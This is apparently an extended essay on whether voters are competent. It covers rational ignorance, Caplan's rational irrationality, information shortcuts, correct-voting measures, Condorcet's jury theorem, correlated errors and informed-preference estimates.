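People who vote confidently on no evidence resemble Caplan's voters only in part. Believing that a jar is red gives people little comfort. Under majority rule, about three quarters of the uninformed students voted in groups of three, compared with about six in ten in groups of seven. If people indulge their hunches because a mistake does them little harm, the uninformed students should have voted more often in the larger groups, where each vote was less likely to matter.

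*Voter Motivation and the Quality of Democratic Choice* (Mechtenberg and Tyran, 2018) reports an experiment in Austria in which voters could leave the decision to someone else. Participants, in groups of seven, played citizens choosing a company for a city construction project. The right choice was worth €25 to each of them. If enough of them signed a petition, the group voted. Otherwise a mayor decided, and they knew he was right either 60 or 90 percent of the time. Voters could pay €0.10, €0.90 or €1.70 for a hint that was right 60 percent of the time.

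Participants bought more hints than the theory predicted, and fewer when hints cost more. They also bought more when they had demanded the vote than when the experimenters imposed it, and this difference was larger than the effect of cutting the price from €1.70 to €0.90. Mechtenberg and Tyran attribute the difference to trust. They argue that a successful petition made people expect the others to inform themselves, and that many were willing to do their share if others did.

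In all these experiments, each voter has a far better chance of deciding the outcome than in a real election. Even in a group of 13, one vote decides the outcome more than a fifth of the time if the other members all guess. The results show that people in small groups are less prone to leave the work to others than Downs's reasoning implies, but they cannot show what people do when their chance of casting the deciding vote is 1 in 60 million.

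### Pushing people to vote

Outside the laboratory, researchers cannot easily change the chance that a vote is decisive, but they can change people's reasons for voting. Victoria Shineman surveyed the same people before and after a city-wide election and used an intensive campaign to get some of them to vote. She concluded in *If You Mobilize Them, They Will Become Informed* (2016) that people learn more once they have a reason to take part. According to a summary of her project on the research-grant site Grantome, those persuaded to vote also learned more about the contests on the ballot.

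This should reassure anyone who fears that higher turnout means more ignorant voters, but it fits poorly with Downs's calculation. The campaign did not make anyone's vote more likely to decide the election, so the benefit Downs had in mind was as small as before, yet people who expected to vote apparently wanted to know what they were voting on.

Shineman studied only one city election, however, and an intensive campaign may make people more interested in the contests as well as more likely to vote. Other ways of raising turnout might not have the same effect on learning.

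### Can people choose to be irrational?

In 2008 the journal Critical Review published responses to Caplan's book. The political scientists Stephen Bennett and Jeffrey Friedman objected even to the idea of rational ignorance, arguing that nobody can know what a piece of information is worth before having it. Caplan (2008), in *Reply to My Critics*, answered that people delete spam unread every day because the kind of message gives them a good idea of its worth, and that Downs's argument requires only a rough estimate.

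Bennett and Friedman's objection to rational irrationality is harder to answer. People who hold an opinion think it is correct, so it is hard to see how they could choose it for comfort while knowing that it might be false. Bennett and Friedman argued that voters who don't know they are wrong are just mistaken, and that incentives don't explain the mistake.

Caplan replied that many actions fall between a deliberate choice and a pure accident. A drunk driver does not choose to crash, but he chose to drink and drive, and harsher penalties make such crashes rarer. Similarly, people can avoid criticism that upsets them or jump to a conclusion they like without deciding to believe something false. The philosopher Jon Elster and the political scientist Hélène Landemore raised a similar objection but allowed for self-deception. Caplan said self-deception was enough for his purposes, as long as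 people deceive themselves less when it harms them more.

This reply shows that his theory is coherent. Whether it is true depends on how much people's beliefs change when they have more to lose by being wrong, and there is little direct evidence on that. A good test would give people more to lose from holding a comforting political belief, then measure whether they still believe it. Studies that pay for correct quiz answers measure what people answer, which may differ from what they believe, and the laboratory elections don't involve comforting beliefs.

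Plain ignorance may also explain the same facts. Farrand's *Critique of Caplan's The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2010) argues that Caplan treats bias as if it were irrationality. People who support tariffs may be doing their best with a poor understanding of markets and slanted campaign advertising. If millions of them hear the same misleading claims, they will make the same mistake, even if none of them finds it comforting. Anger doesn't prove that voters are irrational either, since someone who sincerely thinks a policy will ruin the country has good reason to be angry with its supporters.

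In his answer to Bennett and Friedman, Caplan writes that every normal adult knows that children tend to adopt their parents' religion, and so knows that upbringing shapes belief. He considers someone who knows this negligent if they neither study other views nor suspend judgment. That is a fair criticism of people who are very sure of themselves. But almost everyone is negligent by this standard about something, including matters in which their mistakes can do them serious harm, so negligence alone does not show that people are careless because their mistakes do them little harm.

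Bennett and Friedman also pointed out that the most dogmatic people tend to be those who know most about politics. Caplan agreed that the worst fanatics usually belong to the elite. He explained that only someone unusually committed remains a fanatic despite a good education, but admitted that his theory does not specifically predict this pattern. He explained the errors of politicians and activists, which can do real damage, differently. Their careers depend on agreeing with voters or with one another, so being right may hurt them more than being wrong. Both explanations are plausible, but they make the theory harder to refute because it can now account for irrationality in people with power as well as in people without it.

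### If the incentives are to blame

If Downs or Caplan is right, voters judge badly largely because of their situation. Caplan uses incentives to explain why modern Americans know more about driving cars than about riding horses. A woman who votes on car tariffs without reading about them may spend weeks comparing cars before she buys one. Her careless vote is therefore poor evidence of how well she would judge if her choice decided the outcome.

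Restricting the vote to better-educated people would do little to change these incentives. Even in an electorate of ten million graduates, each would have almost no chance of deciding the result. They might still choose better, but only because of what they had already learned for work or pleasure. Caplan's preference for markets makes more sense given these incentives, since buyers bear the consequences of their own mistakes. But people can't each buy their own trade policy or army, so some choices have to remain collective.

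Another option is to let a small group of ordinary people decide, as juries do and citizens' assemblies can, so that each person's vote matters more. A juror with one vote in twelve has some reason to think carefully. Better incentives may not be enough, though. Payment raised the scores of Prior and Lupia's respondents only slightly, and people can't learn economics in a minute, however much they are paid.

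Overruling voters would further weaken their incentives. If an expert council or an AI system cancelled half of all election results, each vote would be half as likely to decide anything. This would matter little to a selfish voter, whose expected benefit was already only a fraction of a cent. But for the voter who cared about strangers, an evening's reading would be worth $5 instead of $10, and she might reasonably stop reading.

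## Information shortcuts and voting correctly

If learning about politics is rarely worth the effort, voters have good reason to look for easier ways to choose. An information shortcut is a cue, such as a party label or an endorsement, that lets someone choose without detailed knowledge. A steelworker who has never read a trade bill may know that her union opposes it. If she shares the union's aims and the union has studied the bill, she can vote as she would have after studying it herself. In *Are the State's Voters Up to the Task?*, a 2003 Los Angeles Times article, Lupia compared such cues to traffic lights, which spare drivers from having to work out how fast every other car is moving.

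If shortcuts work well, voters could fail civics quizzes and still choose much as informed people with the same values would. Low quiz scores would then be much weaker evidence of bad decisions than they seem.

### When advice is worth following

Lupia and the political scientist Mathew McCubbins worked out when a voter can rely on what someone else tells her. In their model, which Lupia (2004) presents in *Models from The Democratic Dilemma*, a speaker who may be lying tells a voter that a proposal is better or worse for her than the current law.

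Suppose the speaker knows the truth. Let *b* be the probability the voter first gives to the proposal being better, and *c* the probability that the speaker wants what she wants. A speaker who shares her interests tells the truth, and one with opposite interests lies. If the speaker says "better", the voter should now put the probability at

*bc* / [*bc* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)].

A voter who starts at 50 percent and is 90 percent sure of the speaker's good intentions moves to 90 percent. If she is only 50 percent sure of them, the formula gives *b*, her starting belief, so she learns nothing from the advice. Advice from a speaker who knows nothing about the proposal is equally useless. So the speaker can persuade her only if she thinks he probably shares her interests and may know something she does not. To choose well, she must also be right about him, because a speaker who deceives her about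 his interests or knowledge can also persuade her.

Outside pressures can let voters learn from a speaker whose interests differ from theirs. A speaker may tell the truth because lying carries a penalty or because someone is likely to check. Speaking may also be so expensive that only someone with a real stake in the result would do it. A company that spends millions of dollars to defeat a law has shown that it expects the law to hurt it, and even a voter who distrusts the company can use that fact.

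Lupia and McCubbins tested the model by paying people a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly. An adviser who did not always know the result told them "heads" or "tails". The adviser might earn money when they were right or when they were wrong. As the model predicted, penalties for lying and a chance that the advice would be checked could make a stranger's advice worth taking. In a survey experiment with 1,464 people, about four in five heard that a talk show host, either the conservative Rush Limbaugh or the liberal Phil Donahue, supported or opposed spending on prisons, while the rest heard no host's view. Lupia concluded that the host's influence depended on how much people thought he knew and how often they agreed with him, and that shared ideology mattered because it affected those impressions.

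In *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes*, Lupia (1991) showed that without trustworthy cues, even rational voters can vote for the result they like least, which gives wealthy interests an opportunity to manipulate them.

### Five measures on car insurance

Lupia found a good real-world test in California's November 1988 election, when voters faced five competing ballot measures on car insurance. Insurance was expensive and the legislature was deadlocked. None of the measures clearly belonged to either party, so party labels were little help. The campaigns spent over $80 million, most of it from insurance companies, which channelled some of their money through groups with consumer-friendly names.

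The Los Angeles Times' *Voters Splitting Evenly on Nader's Prop. 103* identified the backers of the five propositions. The insurance industry sponsored Proposition 104, which would have introduced no-fault insurance, and Proposition 106, which would have cut trial lawyers' fees. Trial lawyers backed Proposition 100, and a dissident insurer, Harry Miller, sponsored Proposition 101. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader supported Proposition 103, the only one to pass.

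*Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (Lupia, 1994) surveyed people as they left the polls. It asked them which ballot measures would do various things, such as give good drivers a discount, and whether they knew the insurance industry's position on each measure. It then compared voters who knew a lot about the measures and also knew the industry's position with voters who knew only the industry's position and voters who knew neither. A later reanalysis of the data added voters who knew only the measures. The table shows how far each group's vote differed, in percentage points, from the vote of those who knew both.

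| Proposition | Main backer | Knew only the industry's position | Knew only the measures | Knew neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Trial lawyers | 1 | 20 | 28 |
| 101 | Harry Miller | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 103 | Ralph Nader | 1 | 13 | 49 |
| 104 | Insurance industry | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| 106 | Insurance industry | 2 | 26 | 35 |

People who knew little except the insurance industry's position voted almost exactly like the best-informed voters. People who knew the details of the measures but not the industry's position matched the best-informed voters less closely.

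The match was less close than it appeared, because Lupia's scoring was too generous. It gave people credit for leaving wrong options blank, so more than half of a simulated group of guessers would have counted as well informed. If each correct answer adds one to the score and each wrong answer subtracts one, the voters who knew only the industry's position differ from the fully informed by 3 to 8 points, and those who knew neither its position nor the quiz answers differ by 11 to 36. Voters who knew the industry's position are still closer to the fully informed, but this does not prove that the cue caused their votes. People who recognized the insurers' position despite the disguises may have been more attentive in ways the quiz did not measure.

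Lupia also assumed that well-informed voters were a good standard. In *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins tested that assumption with a 2008 exit poll of 1,002 San Diego voters. They asked about Proposition 7, which would have required California's utilities to get half their power from renewable sources by 2025. Early in the interview, they asked whether people wanted much more renewable energy even if it raised their bills. Later they asked how people had voted and whether the utilities had opposed the measure, which they had, along with two factual questions about it.

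People who knew the utilities' position again voted much like those who knew the facts. But neither group was better than the uninformed at voting for what they had said they wanted. Overall, 26 percent voted against their stated preference. Among people who favored renewable energy, 36 percent voted no, while only 12.5 percent of the others voted yes. Burnett and colleagues suspect that many people reject any complicated measure to be safe. Some supporters of renewable energy may have had a better reason for voting no, such as thinking the measure badly designed, so these votes were not necessarily all mistakes. Still, the result means that voting like better-informed people is not enough to show that someone has voted well.

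### What people learn without trying

The political scientist Samuel Popkin argues in *Acquiring Data*, a chapter of *The Reasoning Voter* (1991), that people pick up most of the information they vote on in the course of everyday life. Shoppers notice inflation, homebuyers learn about interest rates, and pensioners find out how Social Security works because they need the money. Popkin reports that about half the electorate could give the unemployment rate to within one or two percentage points. He also reports that 87 percent knew the United States bought more from Japan than it sold there, though fewer than 4 percent could name Japan's prime minister.

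He also defends voters who cannot name laws. During the 1948 presidential election, almost seven in ten American adults did not know what the Taft-Hartley Act was. The law was meant to curb the power of unions, and people who had an opinion on it voted accordingly. Harry Truman won 77 percent of its opponents' votes and 12 percent of its supporters' votes. Many others knew that Truman was close to the unions, even though they did not know the law's name.

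Small signs about a candidate's character can serve the same purpose. In Popkin's best-known example, President Gerald Ford bit into a tamale without removing the husk while campaigning in Texas in 1976, and Mexican American voters could infer that he knew little about their lives. The inference is reasonable but weak, since a president who knows how to eat a tamale may still neglect Mexican Americans. People also learn more about conditions than about remedies from everyday information. A voter may know that the country imports more from Japan than it exports there without knowing whether a tariff would help. Popkin accepts that people rely on the news to connect their own experience with what the government is doing.

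### Counting correct votes

Lau and Redlawsk (1997), in *Voting Correctly*, proposed judging voters by their choices instead of their knowledge. They count a vote as correct if the person would have made the same choice with full information. The standard is based on each voter's own values, so a socialist and a libertarian can both vote correctly for opposing candidates.

One way Richard Lau and David Redlawsk measured correct voting was to run a mock presidential primary, then give participants all the available information about two of the candidates and ask whether they would change their vote. About two thirds kept their original choice. Some may have done so out of stubbornness, but this method at least lets voters judge their own choices.

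The other method uses a questionnaire to record what a voter wants and which considerations matter to that voter. Researchers then score each candidate from −1 to +1 on each consideration. Suppose a voter cares about party, abortion and crime. One candidate scores +1, −0.5 and +0.4, for an average of 0.3, and the other scores −1, +0.5 and +0.2, for an average of −0.1. The correct vote is for the first candidate, who has the higher average. Lau, Andersen and Redlawsk report in *An Exploration of Correct Voting in Recent U.S. Presidential Elections* (2008) that the two methods agreed in just over 74 percent of cases in the mock elections.

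Applied to surveys of real voters, the questionnaire method found that about 75 percent voted correctly in US presidential elections. A later update, quoted by National Review, covered nine elections and found an average of a little over 75 percent. The update concluded emphatically that ordinary citizens can do what democracy asks of them. That conclusion is too optimistic, because a voter choosing at random between two candidates would be right half the time. If everyone who lacked a reliable way to choose had guessed at random, a score of 75 percent would mean that only half the voters had a reliable way to choose.

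The score also depends on the choice people face. Lau and Redlawsk found more correct votes when there were only two serious candidates, when the candidates were further apart ideologically, and when they had similar campaign resources. Lau and colleagues later extended the measure to 69 elections in 33 democracies. Percentages from different party systems need careful comparison because a random choice among five parties would be right a fifth of the time.

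Two features of the questionnaire method make voters look more competent. It counts party loyalty among a voter's considerations, so people who always vote for their party are more likely to be scored as voting correctly. It also accepts voters' policy opinions even when they rest on false beliefs. For example, a man who wants a steel tariff because he wrongly thinks it will raise everyone's wages votes "correctly" when he picks the candidate who promises one. The method therefore measures how well people choose politicians who agree with them, which does not answer Caplan's complaint that many of their beliefs about policy are false.

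### Shortcuts in a simulated campaign

Those estimates do not show whether shortcuts caused the correct votes. To test this, Lau and Redlawsk (2001), in *Advantages and Disadvantages of Cognitive Heuristics in Political Decision Making*, had 657 American adults follow invented presidential campaigns on a computer. Labels such as "Walker's stand on defense spending" scrolled down the screen, and participants clicked on those they wanted to read while the others kept moving. Advertisements interrupted them, and nobody could read everything before voting in a primary and then a general election.

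Lau and Redlawsk recorded how early and how often participants looked up five kinds of cue: party, ideology, endorsements, polls and the candidates' appearance. Over 90 percent of participants used each kind. In the primaries, heavy reliance on party, ideology and endorsements made politically sophisticated participants 20 percent more likely to vote correctly. The same reliance made the least sophisticated participants, who most needed a substitute for knowledge, almost 21 percent less likely to vote correctly.

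One explanation is that voters need some knowledge to interpret cues. Learning that a candidate is a Republican helps a voter only if she knows what Republicans usually want, and an endorsement is useless to someone who knows nothing about the endorser.

But party labels could also mislead sophisticated voters. In one experiment, some participants faced an opposing candidate with conventional moderate views, while others faced one who mixed very liberal and very conservative positions. Relying on the party label raised the share of sophisticated participants who voted correctly from about 55 to 81 percent when the candidate was conventional. It lowered the share from 77 to 58 percent when the candidate had the unusual mix of views, because these participants assumed they knew what the label meant.

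The participants chose how much to rely on shortcuts, so those who relied on them heavily may have differed in other ways. They also had only half an hour to judge unfamiliar candidates and could not ask a friend. In surveys from four real presidential elections, political knowledge made no difference to how useful a given shortcut was, and the distance between the candidates mattered more. So it is too early to conclude that shortcuts generally harm uninformed voters, though the simulation does refute the assumption that a shortcut automatically gives them an expert's judgment.

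### When the label misleads

Political scientists were divided over shortcuts well before these experiments. Kuklinski and Quirk, in *Reconsidering the Rational Public* (2000), questioned whether ordinary people have the background knowledge to apply cues well. Kuklinski, in *The Political Environment and Citizen Competence* (2001), also noted the critics' view that American politics gives voters far less help than supporters of shortcuts suppose. For instance, an advertisement from a group called Citizens for Lower Premiums is a poor guide if insurers fund it.

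Party labels are harder to disguise, but they can mislead voters when politicians break with their parties. Dancey and Sheagley (2013), in *Heuristics Behaving Badly*, compared what Americans believed about their senators with how those senators had voted on seven prominent bills. People interested in politics were the most likely to know a senator's position when she had voted with her party, but also the most likely to get it wrong when she had not. They had made a sensible guess based on her party, and it failed in the cases where a voter would most need to know the senator's own record.

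Voters may make some allowance for this. According to a summary on PoliSciData, a 50-state survey found that people rely on the party label more when judging senators who are loyal to their party than when judging less loyal ones. Most votes in Congress also follow party lines, so the label is usually a good guide to how a member votes.

Gabriel Lenz, another political scientist, doubts that policy guides people's votes as much as the idea of correct voting implies. For *Follow the Leader?* (2012), he used repeated survey interviews with the same people. During the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush proposed letting workers put some of their Social Security taxes into private accounts. When voters learned of his position, those who already preferred Bush came to support the accounts, but those who already supported the accounts did not switch to Bush in large numbers.

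This matters for estimates of correct voting. If a woman votes for Bush and then adopts his view on Social Security, a later survey will find that her vote matches her opinions, even though her opinions played no part in her choice. She may have had good reason to trust his judgment, in which case relying on it was an information shortcut. But she may have adopted his view only out of loyalty to her side, which is partisan motivated reasoning.

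Recent experiments suggest that people follow their party partly because they lack better information. The NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes two large studies of American adults by the psychologist Ryan McKay and a colleague. When people received factual details about a policy, their party's position influenced them less. Conditions designed to make them think harder had no measurable effect. The details mattered more on some issues than on others, and some people may have used them only to work out which position suited their group. Outside an experiment, few voters receive a clear description of a policy when they form an opinion about it.

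### Familiar parties and unfamiliar questions

Shortcuts work best in a contest between established parties that disagree. A voter who wants higher pensions and knows which party has defended them for decades does not need to read either manifesto. If the other party promises to cut them, its attacks on its rival will also help her see the difference. Many general elections resemble this, so low quiz scores are weak evidence that voters in them choose badly.

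Legislators rely on similar cues. They vote on hundreds or thousands of bills, and Lupia points out that they follow colleagues, committees and staff on most of them. A council of experts with a veto would have to do the same on subjects outside its members' expertise, so relying on other people's judgment cannot by itself disqualify voters.

Shortcuts are harder to use on new issues. When a technology or disease first becomes a political question, the parties may have no settled positions and the groups that voters trust may not have studied it, so voters have to guess which old loyalties apply. Lupia acknowledges that shortcuts require enough competition among endorsers, but on a new question the only people talking may be those with money at stake.

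More sources do not help if they all make the same mistake. Suppose both political parties, the steelworkers' union, and the local newspaper all wrongly say that a steel tariff will make the country richer. The steelworker will reach the same false conclusion whether she follows one of them or asks an AI system that learned from what they wrote. She is not competent at this choice by Lupia's test, because full information would change her vote.

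## Whether voters' errors cancel out

Premise 2 of the argument for overruling voters is that their errors do not cancel out. Assessing it requires both mathematics and measurement.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The oldest mathematical reason for trusting large groups is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It covers a vote between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that every voter has the same probability *p* of choosing correctly, that *p* is above one half, and that votes are independent, so one voter being right makes no other voter more or less likely to be right. Under these conditions, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows.

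Take three voters who are each right 60 percent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. For any odd number of voters *n*, the probability is

*P* = Σ [*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)] *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where the sum runs over every *k* (the number of people who are right) from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*.

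A larger electorate magnifies voters' slight tendency to be wrong as much as a slight tendency to be right. If each voter independently has a 51 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 74 percent of the time among 1,001 voters and 98 percent among 10,001. The share of correct votes typically varies by about 1.6 percentage points around 51 in the smaller group, so it often falls below half, but by only half a point in the larger group. If each voter has a 49 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 26 percent of the time among 1,001 voters and 2 percent among 10,001.

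The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists before anyone votes, and a question of values may not have one. In an election, the question itself may be unclear. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* points out, a presidential election may be about who would best serve the public good or about who would best satisfy citizens' preferences, and a vote can be correct by one standard and wrong by the other.

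Voters also differ in competence. If someone who is right 80 percent of the time decides by majority vote with two people who are each right 55 percent of the time, the group is right only about 70 percent of the time. Defenders of epistocracy can therefore use the mathematics to support their view, as Steingrüber and Baum (2025) observe in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* when discussing whether experts or the public should choose the norms that AI systems follow. A large enough panel of experts would also be almost certain to decide correctly if its members met Condorcet's conditions. But someone would first have to identify the experts, and a university degree may be a poor guide to who judges well.

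### The miracle of aggregation

Condorcet's theorem assumes that everyone knows a little. Political scientists use the phrase "miracle of aggregation" for a related possibility, that a group can choose well even when a few people know a lot and the rest know nothing. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro made the best-known case for it in *The Rational Public* (1992), a study of half a century of American opinion surveys. Converse had found that individuals often changed their answers from one interview to the next. Page and Shapiro found that the public as a whole was much steadier, with no significant change on more than half of the repeated policy questions. They argued that each person's answers vary randomly around a lasting preference, and that this variation cancels out in an average over thousands of people.

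Suppose that 2 percent of voters know which of two candidates is better and the other 98 percent guess. If the guessers split evenly, the better candidate gets 49 percent of the vote from them and 2 percent from the informed, and wins with 51 percent. If the guessers split 52 to 48 in favour of the worse candidate, the better one gets about 47 percent from them and loses with about 49 percent in total.

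With so few informed voters, the miracle fails once slightly more than 51 percent of the guessers choose the wrong option. If 20 percent of voters were informed, it would fail only once more than 62.5 percent of the guessers chose wrongly. The result therefore depends on how many voters are informed and how lopsided the guesses are, and a low average quiz score measures neither.

Voters' guesses can easily lean in one direction. Larry Bartels argues in his 2008 essay *The Irrational Electorate* that when millions of voters misunderstand the same fact or see the same vivid advertisement, averaging does not remove the error. The stable public opinion that Page and Shapiro found does not rule this out, because a shared mistake produces stable opinion too. If most people always overestimate what the government spends on foreign aid, polls will show a stable majority for cutting it.

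Even when uninformed voters' guesses cancel out, the informed minority decides the result, and Delli Carpini and Keeter found that this minority is better off than most. If everyone else voted randomly on a question that divides rich and poor, such as the estate tax, people whose interests differ from those of the electorate as a whole would decide it.

### Shared errors and the limits of large numbers

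A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors use up the benefit of numbers. Suppose people estimate how much various tariffs would add to the price of a car. Over many such questions nobody leans high or low, but each person's estimate is typically $100 off. Let σ² be the variance of one person's error (the square of that $100) and ρ the correlation between any two people's errors. The sum of *n* errors has a variance of *n*σ² plus *n*(*n* − 1) shared terms of ρσ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

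σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

As *n* grows, the second part approaches zero and ρσ² remains. The table gives the typical error of the group's average, which is the square root of this variance.

| Number of people | No correlation | Correlation of 0.1 | Correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 10 | $32 | $44 | $61 |
| 100 | $10 | $33 | $55 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.10 | $32 | $55 |

If people's errors have a correlation of only 0.1 with each other, the average of a million estimates is no more accurate than the average of ten independent ones. If everyone also shares a bias on every question, such as estimating $50 too high, the average keeps that bias however many people take part.

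A secret ballot stops people from copying one another in the polling booth, but it does not make their votes independent, because they have already read the same reports and learned the same concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a revised jury theorem by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann that allows for such shared influences. They assume that the evidence available to everyone sometimes misleads, but that it helps voters find the truth to any given degree at least as often as it misleads them to that degree.

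Suppose the evidence is helpful on 70 percent of questions, where each voter is right 60 percent of the time, and misleading on the other 30 percent, where each is right 40 percent of the time. One voter is right on 54 percent of all questions. The majority of a huge electorate is right on almost exactly 70 percent, because it nearly always follows the evidence. Adding more voters cannot raise that figure, and on the misleading questions it makes a wrong majority more likely.

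### When careful voters err together

Voters can choose wrongly together even when they reason perfectly from accurate information, as Susumu Cato shows in *Rational Incompetence of Voters* (*Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, 2025). One of his examples is a candidate who may have dementia, which is hard for voters to detect.

To apply his numbers to that example, suppose the candidate is equally likely to be ill or well. If the candidate is ill, each voter independently has a 30 percent chance of noticing a sign of illness. If he is well, each has a 10 percent chance of noticing something that looks like one. A voter who sees a sign should put the probability of illness at 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75 percent, and vote against him. A voter who sees nothing should put the probability that he is well at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or about 56 percent, and vote for him.

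Each of these voters has drawn the right conclusion. Yet if the candidate is ill, 70 percent of them see no sign of it, and he wins easily. He also wins if he is well, so the electorate chooses correctly only half the time. A single voter deciding alone would do better, being right 30 percent of the time when he is ill and 90 percent when he is well, an average of 60 percent.

Cato distinguishes this from rational ignorance, because these voters want information and use it properly. Experts who saw the same signs would make the same mistake. He adds that if everyone else voted at random, a democracy would reject the sick candidate half the time, while a council of experts would almost never do so. But experts also vote in a democracy, and if the other votes split evenly, even a small group of experts can decide the result. His comparison therefore works only when there are too few experts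 to change the result. He also notes that neither system is better overall, since both are right half the time.

The vote count contains the information voters need. About 30 percent vote against a sick candidate and about 10 percent against a healthy one, so anyone who knew how often people notice such signs could tell the two apart. A rule that rejected the candidate at 20 percent opposition would almost always give the right answer. Majority rule fails here because it needs half the voters to have seen something rare, and cleverer voters would not correct that.

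### Diversity and ability

Shared errors do less damage when people think differently. Lu Hong and Scott Page, an economist and a social scientist, went further in a 2004 paper, arguing that a varied group can outperform a group of the most able individuals. (Scott Page is not the Page of *The Rational Public*.)

Their simulation used a ring of 2,000 positions, each with a random value up to 100. Every problem solver had three step sizes between 1 and 12. A solver with steps of 3, 7 and 12 would check the positions that far ahead, move whenever it found a higher value, and stop when none of its steps led to one. In a group, each solver started where the last had stopped, until none could find a higher value. Ten solvers picked at random reached an average value of about 94.5, compared with 92.6 for the ten that did best alone. The best solvers tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck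 in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem that supports the same conclusion. It assumes that no solver always finds the best position, but that at least one available solver can improve on any other position. A large enough random group will probably include someone who can help wherever the others get stuck. The group of the best individual solvers, when drawn from an enormous pool, consists of near copies of the single best solver, so it gets stuck where that solver does.

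Landemore built on this work in *Democratic Reason* (2013). She argues that nobody knows in advance which problems a country will face or whose perspective will help solve them, so the safest way to get enough variety is to include everyone.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson gave a counterexample to the theorem as Hong and Page had stated it. She argued that the repaired theorem is trivial because its assumptions already guarantee that the varied group succeeds and the uniform one fails. She also argued that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness, which are well known in computer searches, but nothing about diversity among people.

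The theorem's lesson can be useful even if the theorem is trivial, because ten people who all get stuck in the same place need an eleventh who thinks differently. A larger problem is that everyone in the model recognizes a better solution when they see one. Voters who hear a better trade policy may not agree that it is better, and the model includes no vote to settle the disagreement. It therefore describes a committee looking for an engine fault better than it describes an election. It gives some reason to put people who think differently on a panel that can discuss a problem, but very little reason to think that millions of people voting separately will correct one another's mistakes.

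### Estimating what informed voters would choose

How far real voters' errors cancel out depends on how many people err in each direction, which can't be determined from models alone. Researchers have tried to measure this with informed-preference estimates, which use statistics to predict what people would choose if they knew more but were otherwise unchanged. In effect, this applies Lupia's test of competence to a whole electorate.

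As Ahlstrom-Vij (2022), in *The case for modelled democracy*, explains, the researcher starts with a survey that records people's political choices, their demographic traits and their scores on a knowledge quiz. A regression then estimates how the choices vary with the scores and the traits. With a single trait *D* and a knowledge score *K* from 0 to 1, a simple version is

log[*P*/(1 − *P*)] = *a* + *bK* + *cD* + *dKD*,

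where *P* is the probability of choosing one option. The last term lets knowledge move different groups in different directions. The researcher then sets *K* to 1 for everyone, leaves *D* alone, and averages the new probabilities.

This differs from counting only informed people's votes. Suppose a country with equal numbers of renters and homeowners is considering a housing subsidy, and one in ten renters and four in ten homeowners are informed.

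| Support for the subsidy (%) | Renters | Homeowners | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed people | 60 | 40 | |
| Informed people | 80 | 30 | 40 |
| All people, as surveyed | 62 | 36 | 49 |
| All people, if informed | 80 | 30 | 55 |

Counting only informed voters would cut support from 49 to 40 percent, because most of them own their homes. The estimate raises support to 55 percent, because it keeps renters at half the population and treats them all as having the views of informed renters.

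In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), Bartels applied the method to the six US presidential elections from 1972 to 1992, using interviewers' ratings of how well informed each person seemed. People's choices fell about halfway between those they would have made if fully informed and the toss of a coin. The average voter's probability of supporting a candidate differed by about ten percentage points from what it would have been with full information. Many of these differences cancelled out, but the national result was still off by an average of three points. Incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have with an informed electorate, and Democrats almost two points better.

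A three-point shift from one candidate to the other changes the winning margin by six points, which would decide a close election, but most of the elections Bartels studied were not close. The effect is also weaker when estimates allow for abstention. In such estimates for the four elections from 1992 to 2004, greater knowledge mostly raised turnout and strengthened existing preferences. The few changed votes largely cancelled out, although higher turnout helped the Democrats in two of the elections.

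The political scientist Scott Althaus applied the same approach to opinions on policy. According to Ahlstrom-Vij, Althaus's 2003 book *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* found that actual and fully informed opinion differed by an average of 12.8 points for individuals and 6.5 points for the public as a whole. The fully informed public was less conservative on the environment and equal rights, more conservative on moral questions and the limits of government, and more supportive of involvement abroad but less supportive of using force. On nearly half of the questions about how government should work, the correction changed what the public as a whole appeared to want.

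By these estimates, about half of the individual differences remained after averaging on policy questions, compared with less than a third in presidential elections. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured knowledge differently, but it fits what is known about information shortcuts. Voters can use the party labels on a ballot as a shortcut, whereas a survey question about foreign policy usually offers no such cue.

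### Whether knowledge makes the difference

These estimates compare different people, and people who know more about politics may also differ in ways that surveys don't record. Two retired teachers might have the same age, income and religion, but one follows politics closely because she is angry about inequality, while the other ignores politics. If they vote differently, the regression treats the difference as an effect of knowledge, even if the first teacher's anger explains both her vote and why she follows politics.

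Adding more traits to the regression does not clearly solve this. Ahlstrom-Vij argues for leaving out attitudes such as authoritarianism, because learning about politics may change how people express them, and holding them fixed would hide a real effect of knowledge. That is reasonable, but if authoritarian people also tend to learn less about politics, leaving the attitude out makes its effect look like an effect of ignorance. The survey data alone cannot show which mistake is larger. Party loyalty poses the same problem, since Althaus held it constant even though people might have joined a different party if they had been better informed.

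The statistical test behind the evidence that knowledge matters is also easier to pass than it looks. Bartels tested whether adding voters' knowledge to a regression made it fit their votes significantly better. In three of the five elections from 1992 to 2008, adding the number of adults in a person's household passed a similar test, even though that number has little to do with how anyone votes.

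A better comparison follows the same people over time. In *The Varying Role of Voter Information Across Democratic Societies*, Jasjeet Sekhon used surveys that repeatedly interviewed Americans during a campaign. He matched people who became better informed with people who started out similar but did not become better informed. The two groups planned to vote differently in September, but the difference had disappeared by election day. In Mexico's 2000 election, the difference persisted. Sekhon explains that campaigns in established democracies give inattentive people enough cues to catch up, while newer democracies lack the parties, interest groups and news media that supply those cues.

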